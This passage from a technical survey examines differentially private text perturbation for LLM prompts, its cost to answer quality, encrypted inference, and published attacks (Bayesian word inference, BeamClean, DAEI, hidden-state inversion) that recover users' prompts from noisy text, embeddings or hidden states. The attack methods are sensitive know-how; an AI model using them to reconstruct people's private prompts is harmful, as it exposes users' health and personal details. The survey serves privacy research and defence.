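ε is a poor guide to how much usefulness is lost. Carpentier and colleagues perturbed 1,500 news articles with the noise-and-search method and the ranking repair, then had language models summarize them. They scored each summary by its similarity to the original article. For Llama-3-8B with its own token embeddings, the score was near zero up to ε = 250 and close to normal at ε = 1,000. At ε = 500, a fifth of the articles scored below 0.25 and another fifth above 0.62.

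Their solution is to run a small language model on the user's device or the employer's computers:

1. The device perturbs the prompt.
2. The small model carries out the task on both the original and the perturbed version.
3. A program predicts how well the remote model will do, using ε, the similarity between the two prompts, and the quality of the small model's two answers.
4. If the prediction is good enough, the device sends the perturbed prompt. Otherwise it tries a different noise level, or the user accepts the small model's answer to the original.

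With ε alone, the prediction was more than 0.1 too high for 19% of the perturbed prompts, which would have wasted the user's money. This share fell to 15% with Llama-3.2-1B as the small model, and to 7% when the small model also corrected the perturbed prompt's grammar before either model used it. The paper's headline saving of up to 12% of prompts comes from this drop from 19% to 7%. Part of the gain may come from the correction rather than better prediction, because correction also changes the remote model's input. With BART's embeddings and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the remote model, correction made prediction slightly worse. The average saving across the setups was about 8%.

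The check weakens privacy because steps 2 and 3 use the original text to decide what to send. A device that redraws until the score is high will favour versions that the noise changed little. In the extreme case, it would redraw until the noisy text matched the original, and then send it. The privacy guarantee for a single random draw doesn't cover this selection.

### Whether stronger models cope better

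A stronger model may guess what a damaged prompt meant. In the summary test, Llama-3-8B and Gemini scored above 0.7 at ε = 650, while the three small models needed an ε between 1,150 and 1,750. But on the medical and legal questions, the 8B model did almost no better than the 1B model when the device used noise and search. A model can often correct a misspelt word, but if one illness is replaced with another that is spelt correctly, there is no visible error to correct.

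In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested 18 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They deleted words or changed characters at random and compared each model's next-token probabilities before and after. With deleted words, the models' agreement with their clean output fell at almost the same rate, and their agreement curves differed by only 2.0% on average. With changed characters, the curves differed by 4.8%.

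The difference comes largely from how models split text into tokens. Deleting a word changes one or two tokens. Changing one letter makes the tokenizer split the word differently, which changes about three tokens, and the new split varies by model. Larger models kept somewhat more agreement at high rates of word deletion, but size made no clear difference with changed characters.

The word-level noise in this study deletes words, whereas a privacy method usually replaces them with different ones. Tao and colleagues also measured agreement with the clean output rather than correctness. Their result suggests that using a bigger model won't prevent the loss, but they didn't measure the loss from differentially private replacement.

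Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included commercial models in their study of typing errors, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. In a tenth of the words, they either replaced one character with one from a neighbouring key or swapped two adjacent letters. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic.

| Model | Clean text | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
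|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

The commercial models lost less than the small open ones in most cases, but extended reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to the errors. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic. With swapped letters, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70% to 42% on school maths problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters still lost 13 percentage points. Accuracy fell much less on yes-or-no questions about a passage, since the passage often gives the same clue twice. A number in a maths problem usually appears only once, and Zhu and colleagues traced most of the arithmetic failures to damaged numbers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, running a spell-checker or having a model repair the text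 first didn't reliably help.

These typing errors are milder than privacy noise. They alter a tenth of all words, while randomized response at ε = 5.5 per character alters about 85% of six-letter words. GPT-5.4, the newest frontier model in these tests, was given typing errors, not differentially private noise. Newer models may recover more, but a model can infer a word only if the rest of the prompt still gives enough context.

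Providers could also train their models on noisy text. In Tao and colleagues' tests, this raised a Qwen model's accuracy on sentiment by 19% under heavy noise, without reducing its accuracy on clean text. Such training would help users whose provider cooperates, as it did with PPFT.

### Compared with a small local model

Sending a noisy prompt to a strong remote model is worthwhile only if the answer is better than a small local model's answer to the clean prompt. In the summary test, the local model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 0.80 on clean articles. The remote model, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.86 on clean articles and 0.82 on articles perturbed at ε = 1,000, so even very little noise cut its advantage from 0.06 to 0.02. At ε = 500, many users would have done better with the small model.

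The medical and legal questions gave a similar result. The 1B model without noise averaged 76%, compared with 73% for PPFT with the 8B model. The 1B model was well ahead on one of the two medical sets, slightly behind on the other, and about level on the legal questions. Both models had the same specialist training, which an ordinary user couldn't easily repeat.

Errors in a prompt can erase a frontier model's lead over a smaller model that reads the clean text. In the typing-error tests, Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.9% on clean text, higher than GPT-5.4 scored with either kind of error. The tests were easy enough that the two models were only four points apart on clean text, so GPT-5.4 had little advantage to lose. On problems that a nine-billion-parameter model can't solve, the remote model could lose much more accuracy and still be the better choice.

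### Compared with encrypted inference

Encryption could avoid almost all of this loss. With fully homomorphic encryption, the server computes on the encrypted prompt without decrypting it, and only the user can read the result. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) explains why this is slow. The usual scheme for language models can only add, multiply and rotate lists of encrypted numbers. A language model also needs other functions, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, and the server has to approximate these with many additions and multiplications. It can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it has to refresh the encrypted numbers, which takes a lot of computation. The approximations introduce small errors, but they don't change the words of the prompt, as text perturbation does when it replaces one illness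 with another.

Lim and colleagues judged in their 2026 tutorial that existing systems were still "far from practical deployment". On 30 November 2026, the Belgian-American company Belfort released Bel-0, which it calls the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. According to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 processors, starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second. The company says this is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

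At that speed, a 100-token summary takes almost a minute and a 600-token letter takes five minutes. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, says Bel-0 suits summarizing and classifying documents more than live conversation, and that people should use it only with test data for now. The company hopes to make encrypted inference cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029.

Llama 3.1 8B is also the larger model in the medical and legal comparison, where its accuracy was 93% without noise and at most 73% with it. With encryption, a user who can wait a few minutes would get nearly the same result as with the original text, without choosing a privacy budget or losing details. But Bel-0 offers only a small model, and many users could run one of that size themselves. Adding noise to text works with any chatbot, including the strongest, so it is most useful for questions that small models can't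 answer. Researchers have mostly tested it on tasks that small models already do well, such as those using film reviews and news articles.

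## How much of the original text an attacker recovers

Researchers usually attack the perturbation methods they design, and most have used the same simple attack, which guesses the token whose clean embedding is nearest to what the server received. Qu and colleagues used it in 2021, and the Cape and DP3 papers allowed it ten guesses per token. *BeamClean* (Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) calls it the common baseline and proposes a much stronger attack.

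The simple attack is the best possible one under narrow conditions. If the noise spreads equally in all directions, the nearest token is the one most likely to have produced the noisy vector, so an attacker who considers all tokens equally likely and looks at each position by itself can do no better. But an attacker could also use word frequency and context, such as the fact that "high blood" usually comes before "pressure", and the simple attack uses neither. When a method draws replacements from a list, the simple attack also ignores the published probability of each replacement.

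Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* that the simple attack recovered less than 9% of the sensitive tokens in news articles perturbed at ε = 1. A BERT model trained to turn replacements back into originals recovered about three times as many.

### How an attacker uses Bayes' rule

Suppose a vocabulary has three words: "flu", "HIV" and "cold". The device keeps the true word with probability 0.5 and swaps it for each of the other two with probability 0.25, so ε = ln 2. The attacker receives a message containing "flu". The rest of the message mentions a clinic and a course of treatment, so before considering the word "flu" itself, the attacker thinks the original word was "HIV" with probability 0.8, "flu" with 0.1 and "cold" with 0.1.

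Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance that the word would produce the output "flu", then divides each product by their total, 0.275.

| Possible original | Belief from the context | Chance of sending "flu" | Product | Belief after seeing "flu" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flu | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 18% |
| HIV | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 73% |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 9% |

When the word arrived, the odds of "HIV" against "flu" fell from 8:1 to 4:1. That is a factor of 2, the most that ε = ln 2 allows, so the privacy guarantee held. The noise made the attacker slightly less sure, but "HIV" is still by far the best guess, and would be whichever of the three words had arrived.

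Over many messages like this one, an attacker who always guesses "HIV" is right 80% of the time, while the simple attack, which takes the received word at face value, is right 50% of the time. A researcher who ran only the simple attack would report that half the words were safe.

Neither figure measures how much the perturbed word itself gave away. The attacker would also have been right 80% of the time without seeing it. Local DP limits the difference between the two situations, and the limit is easy to derive. Let m(y) be the smallest chance that any word has of producing the output y, and let p be the prior probability of the likeliest word. No word produces y with a chance above e^ε · m(y), so the attacker sees y and guesses correctly with a probability of at most e^ε · m(y) · p. The values of m(y) add up to at most 1 over all outputs, which gives

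success after seeing the output ≤ e^ε · success before seeing it

If an attacker has a 5% chance of guessing a word correctly without seeing the output, then at ε = 1 seeing it can raise that chance to at most 14%. At ε = 3 the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees any protection.

The limit applies to one word with a fixed context. If that context comes from other words in the prompt that the device also perturbed, their privacy budgets add up, and three words at ε = ln 2 can move even odds between "HIV" and "flu" to 8 to 1. The guarantee does not cover context from words that the method leaves unchanged, last week's conversation, or the user's account details.

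### Bayesian attacks on SanText+ and CusText+

Tong and colleagues, who also built InferDPT, turned Bayes' rule into two practical attacks on methods that draw replacements from a list. For each replacement y, the attacker picks the word x that maximizes

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x)

Given the same information, no rule does better than guessing the likeliest word. The chance of being right equals the probability the attacker assigns to the chosen word, so choosing a different word, or choosing at random, cannot raise it.

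The context-free attack applies this formula to each position separately. The first factor comes from the published method. The second is the word's frequency, which the attacker estimates from a shadow dataset, a collection of texts of the same kind as the target's. Tong and colleagues used 1,000 sentences as the shadow dataset and 20,000 others as the private text. The attack adds a tiny constant to every word's frequency so that words missing from the shadow dataset don't get a probability of zero.

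The contextual attack also uses the surrounding words. It takes the ten best candidates from the context-free attack and multiplies each one's score by the probability of the perturbed sentence around it. Nobody can calculate that probability exactly, because the context is itself a long sequence of random replacements, so Tong and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to estimate it. They perturbed each shadow sentence 100 times, swapped a replacement for a guess at the original, and trained the classifier to tell whether the guess was right. An attacker can do the same, since the shadow sentences and the method are both available.

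On movie reviews perturbed by CusText+ at ε = 4, the contextual attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive tokens, and the context-free attack recovered about 48%. The contextual attack's recovery rate was 46.4% higher in relative terms than that of an older attack, which uses a BERT model to reverse replacements directly, so the older attack recovered about 34%.

These rates are much higher than the share of words that CusText+ leaves unchanged. With 20 words in a group and ε = 4, the device keeps the original at most 28% of the time. But the attacker has only the group's 20 words to choose from, and in many groups one word is probably much more common than the others. An attacker who guesses that word will often be right, whatever the device sent. This also explains why the surrounding sentence added only two or three points.

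Context mattered more for SanText+, whose list is most of the vocabulary. Tong and colleagues estimated a ceiling for each kind of attack by assuming the attacker knows the true word frequencies of the private text. On movie reviews at ε = 2, the ceiling was 30% higher with context than without it. The context-free ceiling is exact, but the contextual one relies on a BERT classifier, so a better model might exceed it. The practical attacks came close to both ceilings. At ε = 1.8, the contextual attack was 0.4 percentage points below its ceiling.

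They also attacked people's names in Yelp reviews, which are closer to what users want to hide. At ε = 1, the context-free ceiling was 41.5% higher than the simple attack's success rate, and the contextual ceiling was almost twice the older BERT attack's success rate.

The attacks need little compute and few examples. On one workstation graphics card, recovering 1,000 tokens took less than 5 minutes without context and less than 25 with it. With about 200 shadow sentences instead of 1,000, the contextual attack still recovered 47% of the tokens in movie reviews.

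The kind of examples in the attacker's shadow dataset matters more than the number. When Tong and colleagues used movie reviews as the shadow dataset and attacked pairs of questions and passages at ε = 3, the Bayesian attacks did only about as well as the older ones. Their advantage over the simple attack also disappears at large ε, because the device then usually sends the original word and both attacks make the same guess.

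### BeamClean: a language model ranks the candidates

Tong and colleagues attacked methods that send words. Kale and colleagues attacked noisy token embeddings, which a device sends in designs like Split-and-Denoise. Their attacker has the noisy vectors and the model's embedding table, but neither the rest of the model nor the settings of the noise. The attack, BeamClean, estimates the noise and the text together:

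1. It starts with an empty sentence and a rough guess at how large the noise is.
2. At each position, it adjusts the estimate of the noise to fit the vectors and the candidate sentences so far.
3. It extends each candidate sentence with possible next tokens.
4. It scores each extension by multiplying two probabilities: how likely the noise is to have turned this token's embedding into the vector received, and how likely a language model finds the token after the words before it.
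5. It keeps the best few sentences, 20 in the main tests, and moves to the next position.

The attack is feasible because the attacker keeps only 20 candidate sentences at each position. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10^163 possible texts of 32 tokens. Keeping 20 sentences leaves at most 2.6 million extensions to score at each position, and the attacker can reduce that number by trying fewer tokens.

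Suppose the text so far is "She takes tablets for high blood", and the next noisy vector lies closest to "pressing". The noise estimate makes "pressing" three times as likely as "pressure", but a language model might give "pressure" a probability of 90% and "pressing" 0.01%. Multiplying the two estimates makes "pressure" 3,000 times as likely as "pressing", whereas the simple attack would guess "pressing".

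Kale and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, a model small enough for a laptop, to rank the sentences. The next table gives the share of tokens each attack recovered, or the share of personal details where stated.

| Target | Noise | Simple attack | BeamClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, Llama embeddings | Gaussian, ε = 15 | 42.1% | 74.3% |
| News sentences, Llama embeddings | Laplace, ε = 8.5 | 18% | 86% |
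| Personal details in user prompts | Laplace, ε = 8.5 | 1.9% | 60.0% |
| News sentences, GPT-2 embeddings | Laplace, ε ≈ 9.6 | 17% | 77% |

The third row matters most to a user. BeamClean recovered three in five personal details from text protected by a method that hid 98% of them from the simple attack. Judged by the simple attack alone, that method would look ready for use.

In the last row, the target embeddings came from GPT-2, while the sentence-ranking model was still Llama. The attacker therefore doesn't need the target model, and any language model that handles the same language may work. However, Kale and colleagues made this test easier than a real attack by restricting the vocabulary to tokens that occur in the dataset.

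The language model may not account for the whole gain under Laplace noise. When each number in a vector gets its own Laplace noise, the most likely token is the one whose embedding has the smallest sum of absolute differences from the noisy vector, but the simple attack uses straight-line distance. A rough calculation that treats the token embeddings as unrelated directions suggests that changing the distance measure alone would raise recovery from 18% to about two-thirds. Kale and colleagues did not run that comparison. For Gaussian noise, straight-line distance is already correct, so the rise from 42% to 74% is a fairer measure of what the language model contributes.

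When BeamClean picks a wrong token early on, the error skews the language model's predictions for the rest of the sentence. Keeping 20 candidates reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The attack also needs a powerful graphics card. Kale and colleagues tested it only against noise that doesn't depend on the text, although they designed the formulas for other kinds too. Meisenbacher and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can also guess the original words from perturbed ones.

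### Noisy text embeddings

With a text embedding, the attacker has one vector for the whole passage and can't compare it with a table of tokens. In the best-known attack, Vec2Text, a trained model instead guesses the text from the embedding. The attacker sends the guess to the same embedding service, and a second trained model, the corrector, compares the two embeddings and revises the guess. This repeats until the embeddings stop getting closer. Vec2Text recovers short texts well, but earlier researchers found that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 to each number nearly stops it while hardly affecting search results, so many considered noise a practical defence.

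Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* why the ordinary attack fails. The service adds noise to every embedding it returns, so the embeddings of the target and the guess each contain separate noise. When the corrector subtracts one embedding from the other, the variance of the noise doubles. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the noise in the difference has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 in either embedding. As the guess improves, the true difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrector ends up revising the text to match the noise. Wang and colleagues call this the Double Noise Trap.

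The attacker could embed the same guess many times and average the results, which would remove the noise on the guess. The noise on the target would remain, because the attacker has only one copy of the target.

A denoiser normally learns from pairs of noisy and clean vectors, but this attacker never sees a clean one. Wang and colleagues get around this with a formula that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981. Let y be the noisy vector, z the unknown clean one, d the number of dimensions and h(y) the denoiser's output. On average over the noise, the squared error ‖h(y) − z‖² equals

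‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

The formula does not contain the clean vector z. The first term measures how far the denoiser moves the vector. The second contains the divergence, which measures how strongly each number in the output responds to the same number in the input.

The formula gives the correct average error for two extreme denoisers. One that returns its input unchanged has a first term of zero and a divergence of d, so the formula gives 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², the average squared length of the noise. One that always returns the same vector c has a divergence of zero, so the formula gives ‖c − y‖² − dσ², which averages to ‖c − z‖². An attacker who can estimate σ can therefore train a network to remove noise by minimizing this formula. Sending the same text to the service ten times is enough to estimate σ within about 1%.

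The full attack, DAEI, trains the denoiser in this way and then trains Vec2Text's first model on the denoised embeddings. Next, it trains the two together so that the denoiser preserves information that helps reconstruct the text. Finally, it trains the corrector, which compares the denoised embedding of the original text with that of the current reconstruction. The training data came from up to 7 million public texts, which the attacker can embed through the service. The table shows results on texts of up to 32 tokens. Like BLEU, F1 measures overlap with the original, but it ignores word order. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

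| Attack | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: F1 | GTE-base: BLEU | GTE-base: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, no noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Vec2Text, trained on noisy embeddings | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| DAEI, noisy embeddings | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

On GTR-base, a widely used embedding model, DAEI raised the attacker's BLEU by 154%, recovering most of what was lost to the noise. Before joint training, the denoiser reduced the squared error by only 29%, but this raised BLEU from 0.19 to 0.36. Joint training made the denoiser slightly worse at removing noise, but the recovered text was much better. DAEI also tolerated a wrong estimate of the noise, and BLEU was still 0.40 when the noise was twice as large as in training.

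The small amount of noise limits what we can conclude from this. Wang and colleagues tested σ from 0.005 to 0.02 and did not derive these values from a privacy budget. If the embeddings have length 1, two of them can be up to 2 apart. At σ = 0.01, this gives a Gaussian DP μ of 200, a much weaker guarantee than DEL's μ of 20 to 60, which is already weak. Bringing μ down to 1 would require a σ of 2. The noise would then be about 55 times as long as the embedding, which would make the embedding useless for search.

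DAEI therefore shows that a small, convenient amount of noise doesn't protect stored embeddings. It doesn't show that an attacker can recover text despite noise that meets a strict privacy guarantee. Its results also don't apply directly to noisy token embeddings, where the server receives a separate vector for every token, which gives an attacker much more information.

### Hidden states

Split inference sends hidden states to the server, on the assumption that they are hard to turn back into words. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) presents an attack that recovers the prompt from them almost perfectly. An earlier version of the paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), gives the details.

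The attack works because, in nearly all chat models, the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker with the model's weights runs every token in the vocabulary through the first layers and picks the one whose hidden state matches the first state received. The attacker keeps that token in place, finds the second token the same way, and continues to the end of the prompt. For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,256, this takes at most 6.4 million trials, compared with 10^255 to test every possible prompt. Trying the tokens a language model rates most likely first cuts the work to about 100 trials per position. Most 50-token prompts take about two minutes to recover.

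Graphics cards round numbers slightly differently on each run, so exact matches between hidden states are impossible. The attacker accepts any token whose hidden state is close enough, or the closest one if none is. This is the simple nearest-neighbour attack, except that the attacker compares each hidden state with those the model would compute for candidate tokens placed after the words already recovered.

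Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at six layers from 1 to 26. It recovered 99.7% to 100% of the prompts without error. The next table shows the results on Gemma when they perturbed the model's input or changed its precision. Each ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap in word sequence, is the highest across the six layers.

| Change | ROUGE-L of recovered text | Model's benchmark score, compared with no change |
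|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.93 | 101% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 6% |
| One random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 103% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 92% |

Benchmark scores vary between runs, so the values just above 100% are not real gains. At σ = 0.1 the model was useless, yet the attacker could still read most of the prompt. The attacker has the easier task. The model has to process the noisy vectors through all its layers, where the errors can grow, while the attacker only has to pick the closest of many candidates, at whichever layer makes this easiest. The noise in these tests, as in DAEI's, has no privacy budget.

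Three published schemes shuffle the numbers in the hidden states instead of adding noise, and their designers argued that there are too many possible orders to search. But the attack sorts the numbers before comparing them, so their order doesn't matter, and it still recovered more than 97% of the prompts perfectly. Combining shuffling with noise at σ = 0.01 stopped the attack, with a ROUGE-L of 0.07 and no measurable loss in performance, though Thomas and colleagues warn that a modified attack might still succeed. Their own defence, Cascade, splits the prompt's positions among several servers, so it protects the user only if the servers don't pool what they receive.

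*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) shows that an even simpler attack is enough. The attack starts from random embeddings for all the tokens in the prompt and adjusts them together until the first layers produce the hidden states that the server received. It then rounds each embedding to the nearest token. With the first five layers on the device, the attack recovered more than 98% of the tokens for nearly all the Qwen3 models, which have between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters. Recovering a 100-token prompt takes about 40 seconds on a gaming graphics card.

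With Gaussian noise at a level of 0.1 on the smallest Qwen3 model, 95% of the tokens that the attack returned were correct. At a level of 1, only 4% were correct, but the server's answers were also badly degraded. Running more layers on the device gave slightly more protection. When the device also deleted half of the numbers in the hidden states, the share of tokens recovered fell from 99% with two layers to 70% with seven.

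### Budgets, text lengths and what the attacker needs

Most of these attacks succeeded at large privacy budgets or against noise that had no budget. At ε = 8.5, local DP limits an attacker's gain to a factor of about 4,900 per token, so BeamClean's 86% is consistent with the guarantee. This ε is also hard to compare with others, because Kale and colleagues give the formula for it but not the sensitivity they used. At ε = 1, ordinary local DP limits any attacker's gain to a factor of 2.7 for a single word. Attackers have concentrated on larger budgets because the perturbed text is useful only at those budgets.

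The tests also used short texts. Kale and colleagues cut one of their datasets to 32 tokens, Wang and colleagues evaluated at 32, and Thomas and colleagues mostly used 50, with a few prompts above 200. A text embedding has the same size however long the passage is, so a longer passage leaves less room for each word. On news articles averaging 61 tokens, DAEI's BLEU was 0.08, though it was only 0.10 even without noise. Length is less of an obstacle for attacks on hidden states, because the server receives a vector for every token. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering a 4,112-token input from a model's middle layers with an F1 score of 87 out of 100.

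Whether an attacker has the necessary knowledge depends on who it is. Differential privacy assumes that the method is public, so we should assume the attacker knows the replacement probabilities. A provider that receives token embeddings or hidden states has the embedding table and the weights, and its other customers' prompts would make an excellent shadow dataset. A thief who copies traffic from a server running an open model can download the same table and weights. For a closed model, the thief may have neither, which makes attacks on hidden states harder. The weakest attacker in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, a 2025 paper on models split among several computers, can make only a limited number of queries and has no other data.

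The share of tokens an attacker recovers exactly can overstate or understate what the attacker learns. Common words are easy to restore and reveal little, and BeamClean recovered 86% of ordinary tokens but 60% of personal details. A poor reconstruction can still reveal the subject, however. Fan and Wang designed a defence that aims its noise where it most hinders their own attack, and tested it on a question about why some people like horror films and roller coasters. The recovered text was mostly fragments of code and several languages, but it still contained "enjoy the sensation", "scared" and "roller coast".

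## Whether denoising can help the user without helping the attacker

Suppose a user writes "I take my blue inhaler before I run because of my asthma", and the device replaces only the last word with "bronchitis". A language model could infer asthma from the inhaler and the running, which would let the server answer the real question but would also reveal the illness to the provider. If the device adds more noise, "inhaler" becomes "ladder" and "run" becomes "sign", and nobody can restore the sentence from the text the server receives. Only the device can repair the answer, because only it still has the original.

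If a denoising method can make a good repair from the noisy data alone, anyone who holds that data, including an attacker, can make the same repair. Otherwise, the method needs information that only the user has.

Denoising on the server never breaks the formal guarantee, because the post-processing rule extends the privacy bound to every computation on the noisy text. If a server restores 70% of the words, ε has not risen, since that much recovery was already possible under the original ε. A denoiser's success therefore shows how much the noise left exposed, but its failure is much weaker evidence that the text is protected, because a better denoiser may exist.

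The guarantee also limits repairs on the user's device. The remote model's reply depends on the prompt only through the noisy message. If the device had sent a noisy version of an unrelated prompt instead, the probability of any given reply would have differed by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the total budget for the whole prompt. This gives

chance of a good final answer ≤ e^ε · chance of a good final answer after sending an unrelated prompt

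Suppose the local model gives a good answer 20% of the time when the remote reply is about something else. Sending the real prompt can raise this to at most 54% with a total ε of 1, and to at most 22% with a total of 0.1. The same kind of limit applies to an attacker who guesses a word. At totals in the hundreds, which are common for whole prompts, these limits restrict neither the user nor the attacker.

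Denoising could still help the user get a useful answer without helping the attacker, who may want something different, such as a name or a diagnosis. It would have to restore the request without restoring those private details. Differential privacy does not ensure this, because it does not distinguish between the two kinds of information.

### The error floor in Split-and-Denoise

Mai and colleagues support their case for denoising on the device with an inequality. Let y be a clean vector of k numbers, ŷ its noisy version and D the server's denoiser. B is the largest distance between any two token embeddings, and diamᵢ is the width of the range in which the i-th number of y can lie. The inequality is

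E[ ‖D(ŷ) − y‖² / k ] ≥ (Σᵢ diamᵢ² / 4k) / (e^(ε·B) − 1)

The left side is the denoiser's mean squared error. The paper's formula omits the square, but the text calls it a mean squared error and the proof bounds a variance, so the square belongs there.

The proof assumes an unbiased denoiser, whose average output equals y for every y, so its errors are purely random. When y changes, the average output must change by the same amount, but metric DP allows the noisy input to change only slightly. The denoiser must therefore magnify small differences in its input, which also magnifies the noise. A larger ε lets the input change more, so the denoiser needs to magnify it less.

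The next table shows how quickly the floor falls. It assumes that every number in the vector has a range of the same width and gives the typical error per number as a share of that width.

| ε · B | Smallest typical error of an unbiased denoiser |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 154% of the range |
| 1 | 38% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 50 | Less than a billionth of 1% |

Mai and colleagues compared methods on BERT at ε from 50 to 500. If the two most distant token embeddings are at least 1 apart, the last row applies to the strictest of these settings, ε = 50. When the floor is tiny, the inequality no longer rules out denoising, but denoising may still be hard.

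The top row has the opposite problem. A denoiser that ignores its input and always returns the middle of the range is never wrong by more than 50% of the range, far below the minimum of 154%, because it is biased. Its error stays below the minimum whenever ε · B is below about 0.69, so we can learn little from the inequality about sensible denoisers at strict budgets and almost nothing at loose ones.

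Practical attacks are biased in a similar way. After "high blood", BeamClean favors "pressure" regardless of the vector it receives, because a language model rates that word as likely. This bias makes it wrong more often when the user wrote something unusual, but right much more often overall. DAEI trains its denoiser to minimize total error, without requiring it to be correct on average for each vector. The inequality therefore doesn't apply to either attack.

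It also understates what the server receives. For one token, ε · B correctly limits how far the noisy input can shift, but Mai and colleagues apply the same limit to the text embedding, which depends on every token. Two texts of n tokens that differ in every token can be up to n · ε · B apart, so for a 20-token sentence with ε · B = 1, the exponent should be up to 20, not 1.

Even a valid lower bound on squared error would not limit how much an attacker can read. DAEI's joint training made its denoiser slightly worse at removing noise, but the recovered text improved a lot. An attacker choosing a word from a vocabulary can recover the right one despite a large error in the vector, as long as that word is still the best candidate.

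Mai and colleagues take the poor scores of their server-side denoiser as a sign that the server can't deduce private information. But that denoiser was the same size as the user's and was trained in much the same way. Unlike BeamClean, it had no language model to rank possible sentences.

### What the server knows about the noise

Split-and-Denoise relies on the claim that the server does not know the noise level. "Noise level" could mean the scale of the noise, which ε sets, or the exact random numbers that the device drew. The server can usually learn the scale but not the numbers.

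Differential privacy assumes that the algorithm and its ε are public. In Split-and-Denoise, the provider trains a separate denoiser for each of three groups of privacy budgets, and users download the one that suits their ε. A provider that logs downloads therefore knows roughly how much noise each user adds.

An attacker can also measure the scale. In the setting that Wang and colleagues studied, an embedding service adds Gaussian noise to everything it returns, and the attacker sends it the same text n times. The variation between the returned embeddings gives an estimate of the noise variance, with a relative error of about

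√(2 / (d · (n − 1)))

for embeddings of d numbers. With d = 768 and n = 10, this is 1.7% for the variance and about 0.85% for the standard deviation. A text embedding has so many numbers that ten requests give thousands of samples of the noise.

When the user's device adds the noise, the provider can't make the device repeat a message, but it can install the same software and run it to learn the scale of the noise. The message itself may also reveal the scale, because with the noise distribution that Split-and-Denoise uses, the length of the noise on a 768-number embedding varies by only about 4% from token to token. At high noise, clipping hides this by cutting all the long vectors to the same length.

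The threat model of Gu and colleagues is more accurate. In it, the server has access to the mechanism but not to the private text or the specific noise the device drew. Anyone with that noise could subtract it and read the text, so the noise must be kept as secret as the text.

### Repairs that only the user can make

A repair that uses the original text has no differential privacy guarantee. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for asking questions about documents of up to a million tokens, with a clear boundary between the protected and unprotected parts. The device perturbs the document and keeps a table that pairs each noisy word with its original. The remote model reads the noisy document in pieces, updates a short summary after each piece, and answers from the last summary. The device then uses its table to replace noisy phrases in the answer with the originals,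 except where a phrase could stand for more than one original.

This repair needs no language model on the device, but it can only fix words that the remote model copied from the document. If noise turned a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg and the model concluded that the dose was dangerous, the device could restore the number, but the wrong conclusion would remain.

Liu and colleagues prove that the noisy document, the summaries and the answer before restoration together have the same privacy guarantee as the noisy document alone. The proof doesn't cover the restored answer, but this does no harm as long as that answer stays on the device. It also doesn't cover the user's question, which the device sends unchanged. A question such as "Did the tumour come back after the operation?" reveals a good deal even without the document.

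A repaired answer often leads to actions that other people can see, even if the user never pastes it into another prompt. The user may click a link to an asthma charity, or an assistant acting for the user may book an appointment at a particular clinic. Both actions depend on the clean text, so the ε of the original message doesn't cover them.

Denoising can also help an attacker when a company repairs its text embeddings locally and then uploads them to a cloud database for searching. In tests by Mai and colleagues on pairs of questions, with BERT Base at ε = 100, the average similarity to the clean embedding was 0.10 before repair and 0.86 after. The better the repair, the more text an attack like Vec2Text could recover from the database.

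The provider also trains the denoiser. Mai and colleagues point out that their denoiser can't contain users' data, because they trained it only on public text. But users run the provider's network on their own clean text, so a dishonest provider could train it to hide a trace of that text in its output, and read the trace if the output ever reached a server. The usual assumption that the provider is honest but curious rules out such tampering by the provider, but not by an intruder who replaces the download.

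Even with a trustworthy denoiser, the device needs enough computing power to run it. Gu and colleagues object that relying on a local language model weakens the remote model's role, and the tests of Split-and-Denoise and InferDPT support this objection.

Sending the remote model a noisy version of an unrelated prompt would directly measure how much that model contributes to the final answers. If the answers stayed equally good, the user would gain nothing from sending a noisy version of the real prompt. If they became much worse, the noisy version of the real prompt must have carried useful information about it, which the provider would also have received.

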